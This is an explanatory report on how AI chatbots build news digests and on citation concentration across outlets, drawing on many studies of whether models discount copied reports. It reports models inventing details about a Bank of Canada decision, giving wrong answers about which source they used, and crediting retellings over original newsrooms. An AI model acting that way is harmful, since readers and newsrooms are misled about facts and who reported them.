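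In reply, Barnett keeps much of Lackey's view but defends the principle that she and Coady reject. He says Y's opinion depends completely on X's if anyone who knew X's opinion could have predicted Y's with certainty. When Y agrees with X, we learn that Y trusts X, which is evidence only if we didn't already know it.

For news, it seems most useful to count an outlet's initial decision to subscribe to Reuters as some evidence in Reuters' favour, but not to count its ten-thousandth Reuters story as a further endorsement. Where software posts an agency's dispatches automatically, as on some of the French sites, nobody has judged the individual story.

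A checker's contribution can also be calculated. Barnett supposes that a student called Beth is right five times out of six, and that Chad copies her answers but has a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. If he never changes a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. His agreement therefore doubles the odds that she is right, from 5:1 to 10:1.

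| How Chad reaches the same answer as Beth | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copies without checking | 83% |
| Copies, but would catch half of her errors | 91% |
| Works alone and is equally reliable | 96% |

In this example, checking a copied story provides more than half the benefit of a separate investigation. If Beth and Chad had complementary strengths and rarely made the same mistakes, their agreement could be stronger evidence than agreement between two independent students.

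But not every form of independence is valuable. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth. The proof assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If we instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, the result is reversed.

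Wright concludes that no formal proof can settle the matter without a claim about how the groups reason. He thinks independence helps because it subjects a claim to more critical viewpoints, and that experts can sometimes do better by talking to one another and combining what they know. Such discussion can help a committee or several newspapers investigating together, but unchecked copying adds no evidence, because the outlet agrees with its source whether the source is right or wrong.

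### Whether readers notice

Reports that rely on the same source would do less harm if readers discounted the repetition. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether readers do this by giving people invented articles on whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, a second read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. The 80 people in each group then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the economy would keep improving.

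Compared with a single optimistic article, citing four experts raised confidence by 15 points and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Participants could generally recognise which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting doesn't explain the result.

Yousif and colleagues ran four more versions, each with 240 new participants:

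| What participants read or did | Rise with four separate sources | Rise with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, identifying the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, among people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear seen at a school | 23 | 4 |

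The researchers used student essays to try to rule out one good reason for being more convinced when four journalists cite the same expert. Readers might assume that journalists vet the experts they cite, so that choosing the same one is evidence of the expert's reliability, much as Coady argues. Students had no expertise in vetting sources, yet the result was almost the same. The researchers acknowledge that participants may still have thought the students had picked the most persuasive source.

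In the fourth version, the researchers first asked people which they would find more believable. Half chose articles with separate sources, 16% chose articles with a shared source and 33% said it made no difference. Even those who chose separate sources didn't discount the shared source by a statistically significant amount. But that group was only about half the sample, and a real difference of six points could easily have gone undetected. When the researchers removed the most extreme ratings from the third version, they found a partial discount. The experiments show that people discount repetition too little, not that they ignore it completely.

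With the bear story, by contrast, readers were barely more confident after four articles that relied on one student's account than after a single article. Readers can evidently tell one witness from four when the claim is about something anyone present could have seen.

A follow-up study, *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021), reports three experiments suggesting that the illusion arises when people can't tell whether the original sources are independent. Four economists may all have used the same official statistics, so they don't necessarily provide four separate pieces of evidence, whereas four students who looked at a bear each made their own observation. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), the researchers reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence.

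None of these experiments tested AI digests. The articles in the original study named their experts in blue underlined text made to look like a link. Readers of a digest often have less information about where a claim came from, because the digest's links may show only which outlets carried it.

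## How a digest finds, chooses and merges its sources

Suppose a ferry catches fire near a port. A news agency's reporter phones the coastguard and reports in a dispatch that the fire injured 12 people. Three national news sites publish the dispatch, and a fourth rewrites it without crediting the agency. The local paper sends a reporter to the hospital, where a doctor also says that 12 people were injured. A reader who asks a chatbot about the fire gets a short answer with links to all five outlets.

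| Outlet | What it published | Where its number came from |
|---|---|---|
| National site A | The dispatch, unchanged | The agency's call to the coastguard |
| National site B | The dispatch, shortened | The same call |
| National site C | The dispatch under a new headline | The same call |
| National site D | The dispatch in new words | The same call |
| Local paper | Its own report | An interview with a doctor |

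The reader sees five sources for the number, but it has only two independent origins. If the odds that the number is correct start even and each independent report again multiplies them by four, the chance that it is wrong is one in 17 with two independent reports and about one in a thousand with five.

A chatbot produces an answer like this in roughly eight steps. Companies describe parts of the process, and the order may differ between products.

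| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | A question, standing instruction or reader profile | A decision to search or to answer from memory |
| Writing queries | The request | One or more search queries |
| Searching an index | The queries | Matching pages |
| Ranking | Matching pages | An ordered list |
| Grouping near-duplicates | The ordered list | One page for each group |
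| Selecting passages | The remaining pages | Short extracts |
| Writing | The extracts and the request | The text of the digest |
| Attaching citations | The text and the pages behind it | Links and sometimes outlets' names |

### From the question to the search

A digest can miss every current report if the model answers without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. According to the logs, Google's Gemini visited no web pages for 34% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o visited none for 24%.

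Later results on how often AI models search vary widely. *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini ran a search for only half of 380 requests about mental health. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), ChatGPT ran a search for nearly 99% of prompts.

Without a search, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. For *AI News Audit* (2026), Bridgman and Owen of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy turned search off and asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories. When a story dated from before a model's training data ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of it, but 92% of those answers gave no source. For later stories, some models made up details. When asked about the Bank of Canada's interest rate cut in June 2024, a ChatGPT model replied that the bank had held rates steady.

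A model that searches may turn one request into several queries, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google has said that this produces a "wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than an ordinary search. More queries should find more pages, but several queries about a ferry fire can all lead to the same news report on different sites. A reader's profile can also change the queries and therefore the sources they find.

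The original may also be in another language. Bridgman and Owen tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude on two French-language articles. Neither product found the Radio-Canada article, and the La Presse Canadienne article turned up only through English-language syndication.

### Which pages a search can reach

The queries search an index, a catalogue of pages that automated programs called crawlers have collected. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a link in the company's AI answers only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out. Google has also begun testing a switch, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that removes a site from its AI search features. Sites that use the switch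 get no visits from those features.

A publisher that blocks crawlers keeps its own pages out of a digest, but not other outlets' versions of its stories. If the local paper in the ferry example blocks crawlers and another site summarizes the paper's interview with the doctor, a digest can still use the interview, but it will link to the other site.

Several chatbots may also share a search index. In *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, Microsoft says that its technology for supplying AI systems with current information "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market", including ChatGPT and its own Copilot. This is a sales claim, and it doesn't specify how much each assistant relies on the service. But if two chatbots search the same index, a reader who checks one against the other may find the same gaps in both.

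Licences can give AI companies access to articles their crawlers couldn't otherwise reach. Bridgman and Owen list The Washington Post, The Guardian, AP and News Corp among the publishers that have signed deals with OpenAI, Google or Meta. As of March 2026, no Canadian news organisation had a comparable deal, and the country's major publishers were suing OpenAI. Licensing could therefore steer a digest about Canada towards foreign outlets. AI companies reveal little about how they choose pages, as Strauss and colleagues point out, so it isn't clear whether a licence also improves an outlet's ranking.

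### Ranking, grouping and cutting

Ranking can put a retelling above the original. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested models that score how well a text matches a query. Scores rose when a text repeated the main name in the query and fell as the text got longer. A long investigation could therefore score below a short summary of it.

Commercial search engines also rank pages partly by prominence. Microsoft's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* lists clicks, links and engagement among the signals that affect ranking, and these favour sites with large audiences. Copies divide the signals among several addresses, so wide republication can lower an article's rank.

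Even a ranking with no bias towards copies would often leave out the original, because a digest uses so few pages. If 20 pages about a story, only one of them the original, rank equally and the system picks five at random, the original has a 25% chance of being picked.

Measurements of how many pages digests use vary. In the 2025 logs, the median answer drew on two pages for GPT-4o, four for Gemini and ten for Perplexity's Sonar. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer from ChatGPT and 7.9 from Perplexity, but *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* counted 6.9 for ChatGPT and 16.4 for Perplexity. The number probably depends on the questions and the product version as much as on the company.

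Before the model writes, the system may group near-identical pages and choose one to represent each group. Microsoft says AI systems often do this. In the ferry example, sites A, B and C would become one source, and the reader would see three links instead of five. That is closer to the number of original sources, but the link kept for A, B and C may not lead to the outlet that reported first. Microsoft warns that the chosen page may be out of date and that syndication makes the original harder to identify. It advises publishers to ask their partners to add a canonical tag, a line of code that gives the original article's address.

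Grouping by wording would probably miss site D's rewrite. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. But when three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles, the program detected none of the rewrites. A second program, which checked whether an article added new names, numbers or quotations, detected 91% of the rewrites by one of those models. It recognised only 17% of articles in which journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

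The system then cuts the remaining pages down to extracts. Microsoft's Web IQ, for example, has a passage selection stage, according to Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Web IQ, a Bing-powered search system built for AI agents*. An extract might include the number of injured but leave out the sentence that credits the agency or the coastguard. The model would then have little evidence that two extracts came from the same phone call.

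### Whether language models discount copies

Suppose the doctor had told the local paper that nine people were injured. The model might receive the agency's number four times and the doctor's once. A careful editor would treat these as two conflicting sources and call the hospital again.

Early work on how models handle such conflicts looked at individual documents. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that models relied too heavily on how relevant a document was to the question. Many stylistic changes meant to make a text more persuasive to people either had no effect on models or made the text less persuasive to them.

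More recent experiments have tested repetition directly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't check the claims against what they had learned in training. The table shows the share each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
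|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could make little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but the model accepted every claim when the wording varied. A rewrite like site D's may therefore make it more likely to accept a claim than another exact copy would.

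Gemini 2.5 Pro also overcorrected when given the note. It should have counted three copies of one story as one report, which would have put its acceptance rate near 64%. Instead, the rate fell to zero, and the model also rejected true claims about invented people.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the amount of text. They gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

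The researchers then gave the models a claim from two social media accounts that conflicted with one from a government agency. When the accounts' claim appeared once, under both names, the models still chose the agency's version. When it appeared twice, they switched to the accounts' version, even if both copies came from the same account. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Giving one small model extra training and also telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

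Outlets' names can still affect whether a model accepts a claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three different outlets. No source in that test contradicted the claims, which may explain why the result differs from Schuster and colleagues'.

How software divides text into records also affects how much weight a language model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text added 10 to 33 percentage points to the probability that models gave to the answer it supported. Merging text from four separate documents into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Grouping reports too readily can therefore give an independent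 report less weight than it deserves.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on disputed yes-or-no questions, using real web pages. Each model received up to ten documents that contradicted its initial answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than the web pages, so repetition might not explain the whole gap.

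Repetition had less influence when the model started with one document on each side. In that setup, different documents had more effect than paraphrases on the largest model tested, though paraphrases sometimes still had more effect on smaller models. Documents that came first also had slightly more influence, so a page's rank can matter even after the digest has selected it.

A model can identify two documents as sharing a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 papers from clinical trials. When asked which of two new papers came from a separate trial, it was right all ten times on each of three medical topics. When asked to weigh the evidence for a claim, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent support all five times on each topic. Telling it to group papers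 by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none on each of two further topics.

Five topics are a small sample. News is also harder to group by original source than medical research, because a rewritten dispatch may have nothing that identifies its source, while clinical trials have registration numbers.

Removing copies before the model sees them looks more promising than warning it about them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this with false claims inserted into real news articles. When phi4 saw only one report from each group of copies, its acceptance of false claims spread by rewritten articles fell from 67% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The filter didn't help when two outlets had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

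Most of these experiments used small or older models, and none tested a complete commercial news digest. They show that models don't reliably discount copies, but they don't measure how often a current product gets a story wrong for this reason.

### Which outlets get the credit

The links under a digest don't show everything the system read. In Strauss and colleagues' logs, the median Sonar answer drew on ten pages and cited five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o appeared to cite almost everything it read, but 7% of its citations were missing from its logs, which suggests the logs were incomplete.

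Models often answer incorrectly when asked which source they used. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on only 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for guessing among about nine documents.

Bridgman and Owen measured how this affects newsrooms in the second part of their audit. They chose 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets, and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with search turned on, about the same topics. The questions didn't mention the outlets or ask for sources.

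Although 52% of the answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The 28% overstates the credit given to the original newsroom because it counts any Canadian source. Only 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the model, named the outlet that had published the article. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers, so they could give credit.

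The share of answers that covered at least some of an article's distinctive findings ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini. A language model judged which answers qualified, and most of those that did were partial summaries.

Paywalls made little difference to which articles the models covered. Models covered distinctive findings from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. Bridgman and Owen think the models usually found a free version of the same story elsewhere. Some logs contained direct citations of paywalled pages, and the answers reproduced long passages from them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had got through the paywall or found a stored copy.

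In one case, the Toronto Star reported on a cancelled condominium project at Cloverdale Mall, and Toronto Life retold the story in a free article. The consumer version of Claude found facts from the Star's report but credited them to Toronto Life. The link was accurate in that Toronto Life had published the facts, but a reader would have had no reason to think they came from the Star.

Retellings have an advantage over an original like the Star's because they are often free to read and there may be many of them. A system that groups the versions together may choose any of them, and it cites the page it fetched, whoever did the reporting. If it chooses a retelling, the original outlet loses both the credit and the visit, which can reduce its income.

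### What outsiders can't see

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) calls the process of retrieving and writing news answers "largely opaque". Google and Microsoft explain in general terms how a page becomes eligible and why duplicates cause problems. Their guidance doesn't say how much each ranking signal counts, how two news stories are judged to be duplicates, or how one is chosen to keep. Readers also can't see which extracts the model received or which pages it read but didn't cite.

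Researchers who test these systems from outside often use an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model, which may not behave like the consumer product. *Sources of Truth* found that Google's API model cited 457 different sites in English and AI Overviews cited 468, so the API model was a fair guide to the number of sites AI Overviews used. But OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini cited 21 sites, while ChatGPT cited 641. Bridgman and Owen's main results also come from APIs, which makes their figures for ChatGPT less certain. They checked ten questions by hand in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and both sometimes credited Canadian outlets well when search was on.

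## How concentrated the cited sources are

The number of sites an AI system cites doesn't show how much it depends on each one. ChatGPT cited 641 sites in *Sources of Truth*, but one of them could have received half the citations while most of the others received one or two. Researchers who study AI citations have borrowed the measures economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

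### Measures of concentration

The concentration index, or HHI (short for Herfindahl–Hirschman index), adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If one outlet receives every citation, the HHI is 100², or 10,000. If ten outlets receive 10% each, it is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. An outlet with 20% of the citations adds 400 points, while twenty outlets with 1% each add 20 points in total.

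Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same concentration. An HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal outlets, even if the system cited hundreds.

The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, measures inequality among the outlets that received at least one citation. It runs from 0, when they all received the same number, to nearly 1, when one received almost everything:

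*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*U*²*x̄*)

Here *U* is the number of outlets, *x*ᵢ is the number of citations to outlet *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of citations per outlet. The formula divides the average difference in citations between two outlets by twice that average.

The Gini index and the HHI can move in opposite directions. If a system cites Reuters and AP 100 times each and no other outlet, the Gini index is 0, because the two are cited equally, and the HHI is 5,000. If the system then also cites 50 local papers once each, the Gini index rises to 0.76 while the HHI falls to about 3,200. The Gini index makes the system look worse even though readers have gained 50 sources. The HHI and the effective number better indicate how many outlets a system relies on.

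### What three companies' models cited in 2025

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two AI systems and pick the better one. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 links in the answers, 9% went to news outlets.

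OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to AP. The Financial Times came next with 7.0%, then Axios with 6.7%. The top 20 outlets together received 67.3%. Yang calculated Gini indexes and not HHIs, but the shares of the top 20 are enough to work out an HHI:

22.8² + 12.2² + 7.0² + 6.7² + … = 520 + 149 + 49 + 45 + … ≈ 798

The other 687 outlets add at most 13 points to the HHI, because none had a larger share than the twentieth outlet's 0.4%. The HHI is therefore about 800, and the effective number of outlets is about 12. This means that although OpenAI's models cited 707 news outlets, their citations were about as concentrated as if 12 outlets had shared them equally. Reuters alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the HHI.

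| Company | News outlets cited | Share of top 20 | HHI | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 800–810 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 70–125 | 80–145 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 50–105 | 95–190 | 0.77 |

The ranges allow for the unknown shares of outlets outside the top 20. Google's models cited the Indian site Indiatimes most, with 4.3% of their news citations, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most, with 3.2%. Even at the low end of the ranges, both companies' models spread their citations more than six times as widely as OpenAI's. Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google because it cited so many outlets only once or twice, like the 50 local papers in the example.

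Citations from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated, but they also went to high-quality outlets most often. Among news citations with a quality rating, the share that went to these outlets was 96.2% for OpenAI, 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity.

The companies also favoured different outlets. Yang scored the similarity of two models' citations from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (the same outlets in the same proportions). Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. The public as a whole therefore draws on more outlets than the users of any one product. If OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each supplied a third of the news citations that people saw, Reuters' share would be about 8%.

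### Citations compared with web traffic

Readers favour a few big outlets too, so a high HHI doesn't prove that AI systems have narrowed the range of sources. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with visits to the same outlets. They took the citation counts from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools and records how five AI systems answer questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. For each country and system, they divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic. A ratio above 1 means the citations are more concentrated than the audience.

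| AI system | Median ratio by outlet | Median ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

By outlet, citations were more concentrated than traffic in 51 to 65 of the 76 countries, depending on the system.

The ratios are lower when outlets with the same owner count as one, because large groups run many sites and traffic is already more concentrated by owner. Averaged over the five systems, the HHI rose more by owner (600 points) than by outlet (445 points), but the ratio was lower (1.38 compared with 1.57). The owner figures are also less certain, because they cover at most 54 countries and the researchers could identify an owner for only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that the AI systems cited.

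The AI systems' choices of outlets were more similar to one another than to readers' choices. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by how often each system cited them, and the median correlation between two systems was 0.65. It would have been about 0.26 if the systems had shared only a tendency to cite popular outlets.

This seems to contradict Yang's finding that different companies cite different outlets, but both may be true because the measures differ. The most-cited outlets dominate Yang's similarity score, while a ranking gives a small newspaper as much weight as Reuters. AI systems may therefore differ in the outlets they cite most and still neglect the same small newspapers.

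Carragher and Carley acknowledge that some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, because AI answers cite few sources by design. If ten pages answer a question equally well and a system always cites the same three, the other seven get no citations. Readers with a full list of results would have visited at least some of them.

The Ahrefs questions also lean towards English and the United States. English-language outlets received 61.9% of the citations but only 40.1% of the traffic. This doesn't seem to explain why citations were more concentrated than traffic, because they still were in 14 of 16 countries when the researchers looked only at English-language outlets.

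Repeating the comparison with data from AI Search Arena, where about 40% of prompts were in other languages, gave results that pointed the same way but covered few countries. Small samples also push an HHI up by chance. If a system picks at random from 100 equally likely outlets, the true HHI is 100, but a sample of 100 citations will give about 199 on average.

The size of the gap depends partly on how many outlets the comparison includes. It shrank when Carragher and Carley raised the number of outlets per country from 10 to 30.

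### If readers followed the citations

On 6 October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley estimate that the merger raised the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9%. If all ordinary search traffic instead passed through Google's AI Overviews and reached outlets in proportion to their citations, they estimate that concentration would rise by 33.3% in the US and 26.3% in the median country.

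The comparison is between a merger that has happened and an extreme, hypothetical case in which AI Overviews take over all search traffic. Because the HHI squares each share, moving only a fraction of that traffic would produce at most the same fraction of the full rise. By these estimates, AI Overviews would have to take over at least 30% of search traffic to match the merger's effect.

More citations may also not bring an outlet more traffic. Carragher and Carley mention an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in twenty, and they say that only data collected over time can settle the question. But people who never visit an outlet can still read its reporting in the summary, so the concentration of citations can matter for public knowledge even if traffic doesn't change.

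### Comparisons with other ways of finding news

Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, Minici and colleagues asked three AI models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They looked up the same topics on Google News, which is a useful comparison because it also uses software to choose stories.

| System | Links returned | Different sites in total | Average number of sites per topic |
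|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

All three models cited far fewer sites in total than Google News. Gemini returned about half as many links, so it had fewer chances to cite a new site. On individual topics it came closest to Google News, and the difference was not statistically significant. But it reused the same sites across topics. Its average site appeared under about three topics, compared with about two for the other models and 1.6 for Google News.

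Only GPT-4o-Mini had a significantly higher Gini index than Google News. It also gave OpenAI's media partners higher positions and more links than the other systems did. A partnership may give a model access to articles that its competitors can't use, so this doesn't prove that the deals included more prominent placement.

In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and found heavy dependence on single outlets. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the leading outlet's share of each tool's links to news publishers. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited that outlet.

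| AI tool | Top outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% | 5.9 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% | 7.3 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% | 10.4 |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% | 13.7 |

The last column follows from the top outlet's share of links. For AI Overviews, the BBC's 41% share alone contributes 41², or 1,681 points, and other outlets can only add to that. The effective number therefore can't exceed 10,000 / 1,681, or about 5.9.

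The study was small. An AI model wrote the questions, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. Publishers' decisions to block AI companies' crawlers also affected the results. The BBC blocks them and didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini at all, which left a larger share for other sources. Despite the block, it was Perplexity's top source. Perplexity says it respects such blocks but also works with other companies' crawlers.

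In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, Nielsen calculated HHIs for four AI tools from IPPR's figures for the top ten outlets on each. All were far higher than the HHIs for online news in the UK in 2017, whether people went directly to a news site or arrived through search, aggregators or social media. Nielsen points out that most of the 2017 data came from tracking what real people read, while the AI data came from test questions. Nielsen also mentions French research by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, who used a somewhat different method and got results around 2,000, the level at which Nielsen considers a market highly concentrated.

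More recent traffic data make the British result less striking, at least for Google's AI Overviews. According to Carragher and Carley, the BBC receives 40% of visits to UK news outlets with a known owner, almost the same as its 41% share of news links in AI Overviews. AI Overviews may therefore have matched the British public's existing reliance on the BBC. ChatGPT and Gemini are better evidence of a change, because they left out the BBC, the country's most popular news source, and relied heavily on a different one.

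The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation also found that a few outlets dominated when it asked five AI systems for current news on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. According to Fink & Fuchs, a communications agency that summarized the study, the answers to 675 prompts contained 4,811 citations to 554 sites, many of which appeared only once. ChatGPT cited the newspaper Welt more often than its next nine sources combined. Welt belongs to Axel Springer, which has a partnership with OpenAI.

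Perplexity cited the most news outlets in Yang's data but the fewest sites in the German study, where it gave 930 links to 117 sites and Claude gave 900 links to 209 sites. The questions may explain the difference, since the German researchers kept to five subjects and AI Search Arena's users could ask about anything. Whatever the reason, we can't infer much about a company's rank in one audit from its rank in another.

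Concentration also depends on whether people use ChatGPT through its website or OpenAI's API. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues in which Welt and Bild, both Axel Springer papers, received about 13% of references on the website but only 2% through the API. Welt was the top source on the website and ranked 61st in the API. Audits that use APIs, as Minici and colleagues' did, may therefore miss a dependence on particular publishers that ordinary users encounter.

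### Outlets are not origins

All these studies measure which outlets AI systems cite, but a citation doesn't show who did the reporting. Suppose a system gives 20 answers about a coup that all make the same claim about who led it. The table shows three sets of citations the system might attach to those answers.

| What the 20 answers cite | HHI by outlet | Effective number of outlets | Independent origins of the claim |
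|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters every time | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 different sites that copied the Reuters report | 500 | 20 | 1 |
| Five papers with their own reporters there, four times each | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |

The 20 sites that copied Reuters have the lowest, and therefore best, HHI, but they provide no more evidence than Reuters alone. The five papers have a much higher HHI, even though five reporters looked into the claim.

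The German study, for example, found that Claude had cited sites from Pravda, a Russian disinformation network, as ordinary news sources. Fink & Fuchs and the OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026), a page with an AI-written summary, both repeat the finding. A digest could cite both, even though they draw on the same study. The Pravda links also made Claude's range of sources look wider, so a low HHI isn't always a good sign.

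Copying can greatly change a concentration index. If a system divides its citations equally among 100 outlets, the effective number is 100. Boumans and colleagues found that 48.4% of the articles in their Dutch sample came mainly from one news agency. If the same share of the system's cited articles did, and the agency got the credit for them, the HHI would rise from 100 to about 2,370 and the effective number would fall to about four.

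This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI's models really relied on less reporting than Perplexity's in Yang's data. Four of Perplexity's ten most-cited outlets were the web portals Yahoo, 163.com, Sohu and Sina. In Paterson's research on portals in the 2000s, most of the text on big international stories matched Reuters or AP. If today's portals still depend heavily on other people's reporting, some of the variety in Perplexity's citations comes from different sites carrying the same reporting.

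Citing Reuters directly can be better than citing a rewrite of its story, because the reader sees who did the reporting and avoids any mistakes the rewrite introduced. But if the Reuters link replaces a link to a local paper that sent its own reporter, the reader loses an original source. The HHI can rise by the same amount in both cases.

An outlet index can also exaggerate dependence. The 22.8% of citations that went to Reuters covered many different events, so a mistake in one dispatch wouldn't affect the rest. The agency's blind spots are a bigger worry because they could affect its coverage of many events.

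Grouping outlets by owner can still overcount the original sources, since newspapers with different owners can buy the same wire story. Minici and colleagues assume that "each outlet typically represents a distinct editorial perspective". That may be reasonable for opinions and the choice of stories, but the studies of wire copy show that different outlets often take their facts from the same source.

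### What a count of origins would need

None of these audits counts original sources. Yang, Carragher and Carley, and Minici and colleagues count web domains, and IPPR's published figures count news brands. Other studies have used parts of the method needed to count original sources. Pew's researchers traced new information in Baltimore's news by hand, and Bridgman and Owen checked whether AI models credited the Canadian newsrooms that had published particular articles.

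Counting the original sources behind an AI digest would have to start with individual claims, because one answer can combine a well-supported fact with a number that only one reporter obtained. Researchers would save every cited page when the digest appeared, in case the page changed later. They could then trace each claim through credits, publication times and shared passages. Text-matching software would find straightforward copies, but people would have to look for rewrites and sometimes ask newsrooms what they had checked.

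The researchers would also need a rule for sources that are only partly independent, such as two reporters who phone the same spokesman or a paper that checks an agency's story before printing it. They could publish two totals, a strict one that counts only separate witnesses or documents and a looser one that counts every newsroom that made its own inquiries.

The work would be slow but feasible. A random sample of 200 claims would let researchers estimate the share that rely on a single original source to within about seven percentage points.

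They would also have to trace a similar sample from Google News, ordinary search results or newspaper front pages, because much of the news there comes from the agencies too. If 70% of the claims had one origin in both the digests and the front pages, the digests wouldn't have reduced the number of original reports behind the news, even if they cited far fewer outlets.

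## Whether personalization gives readers different sources

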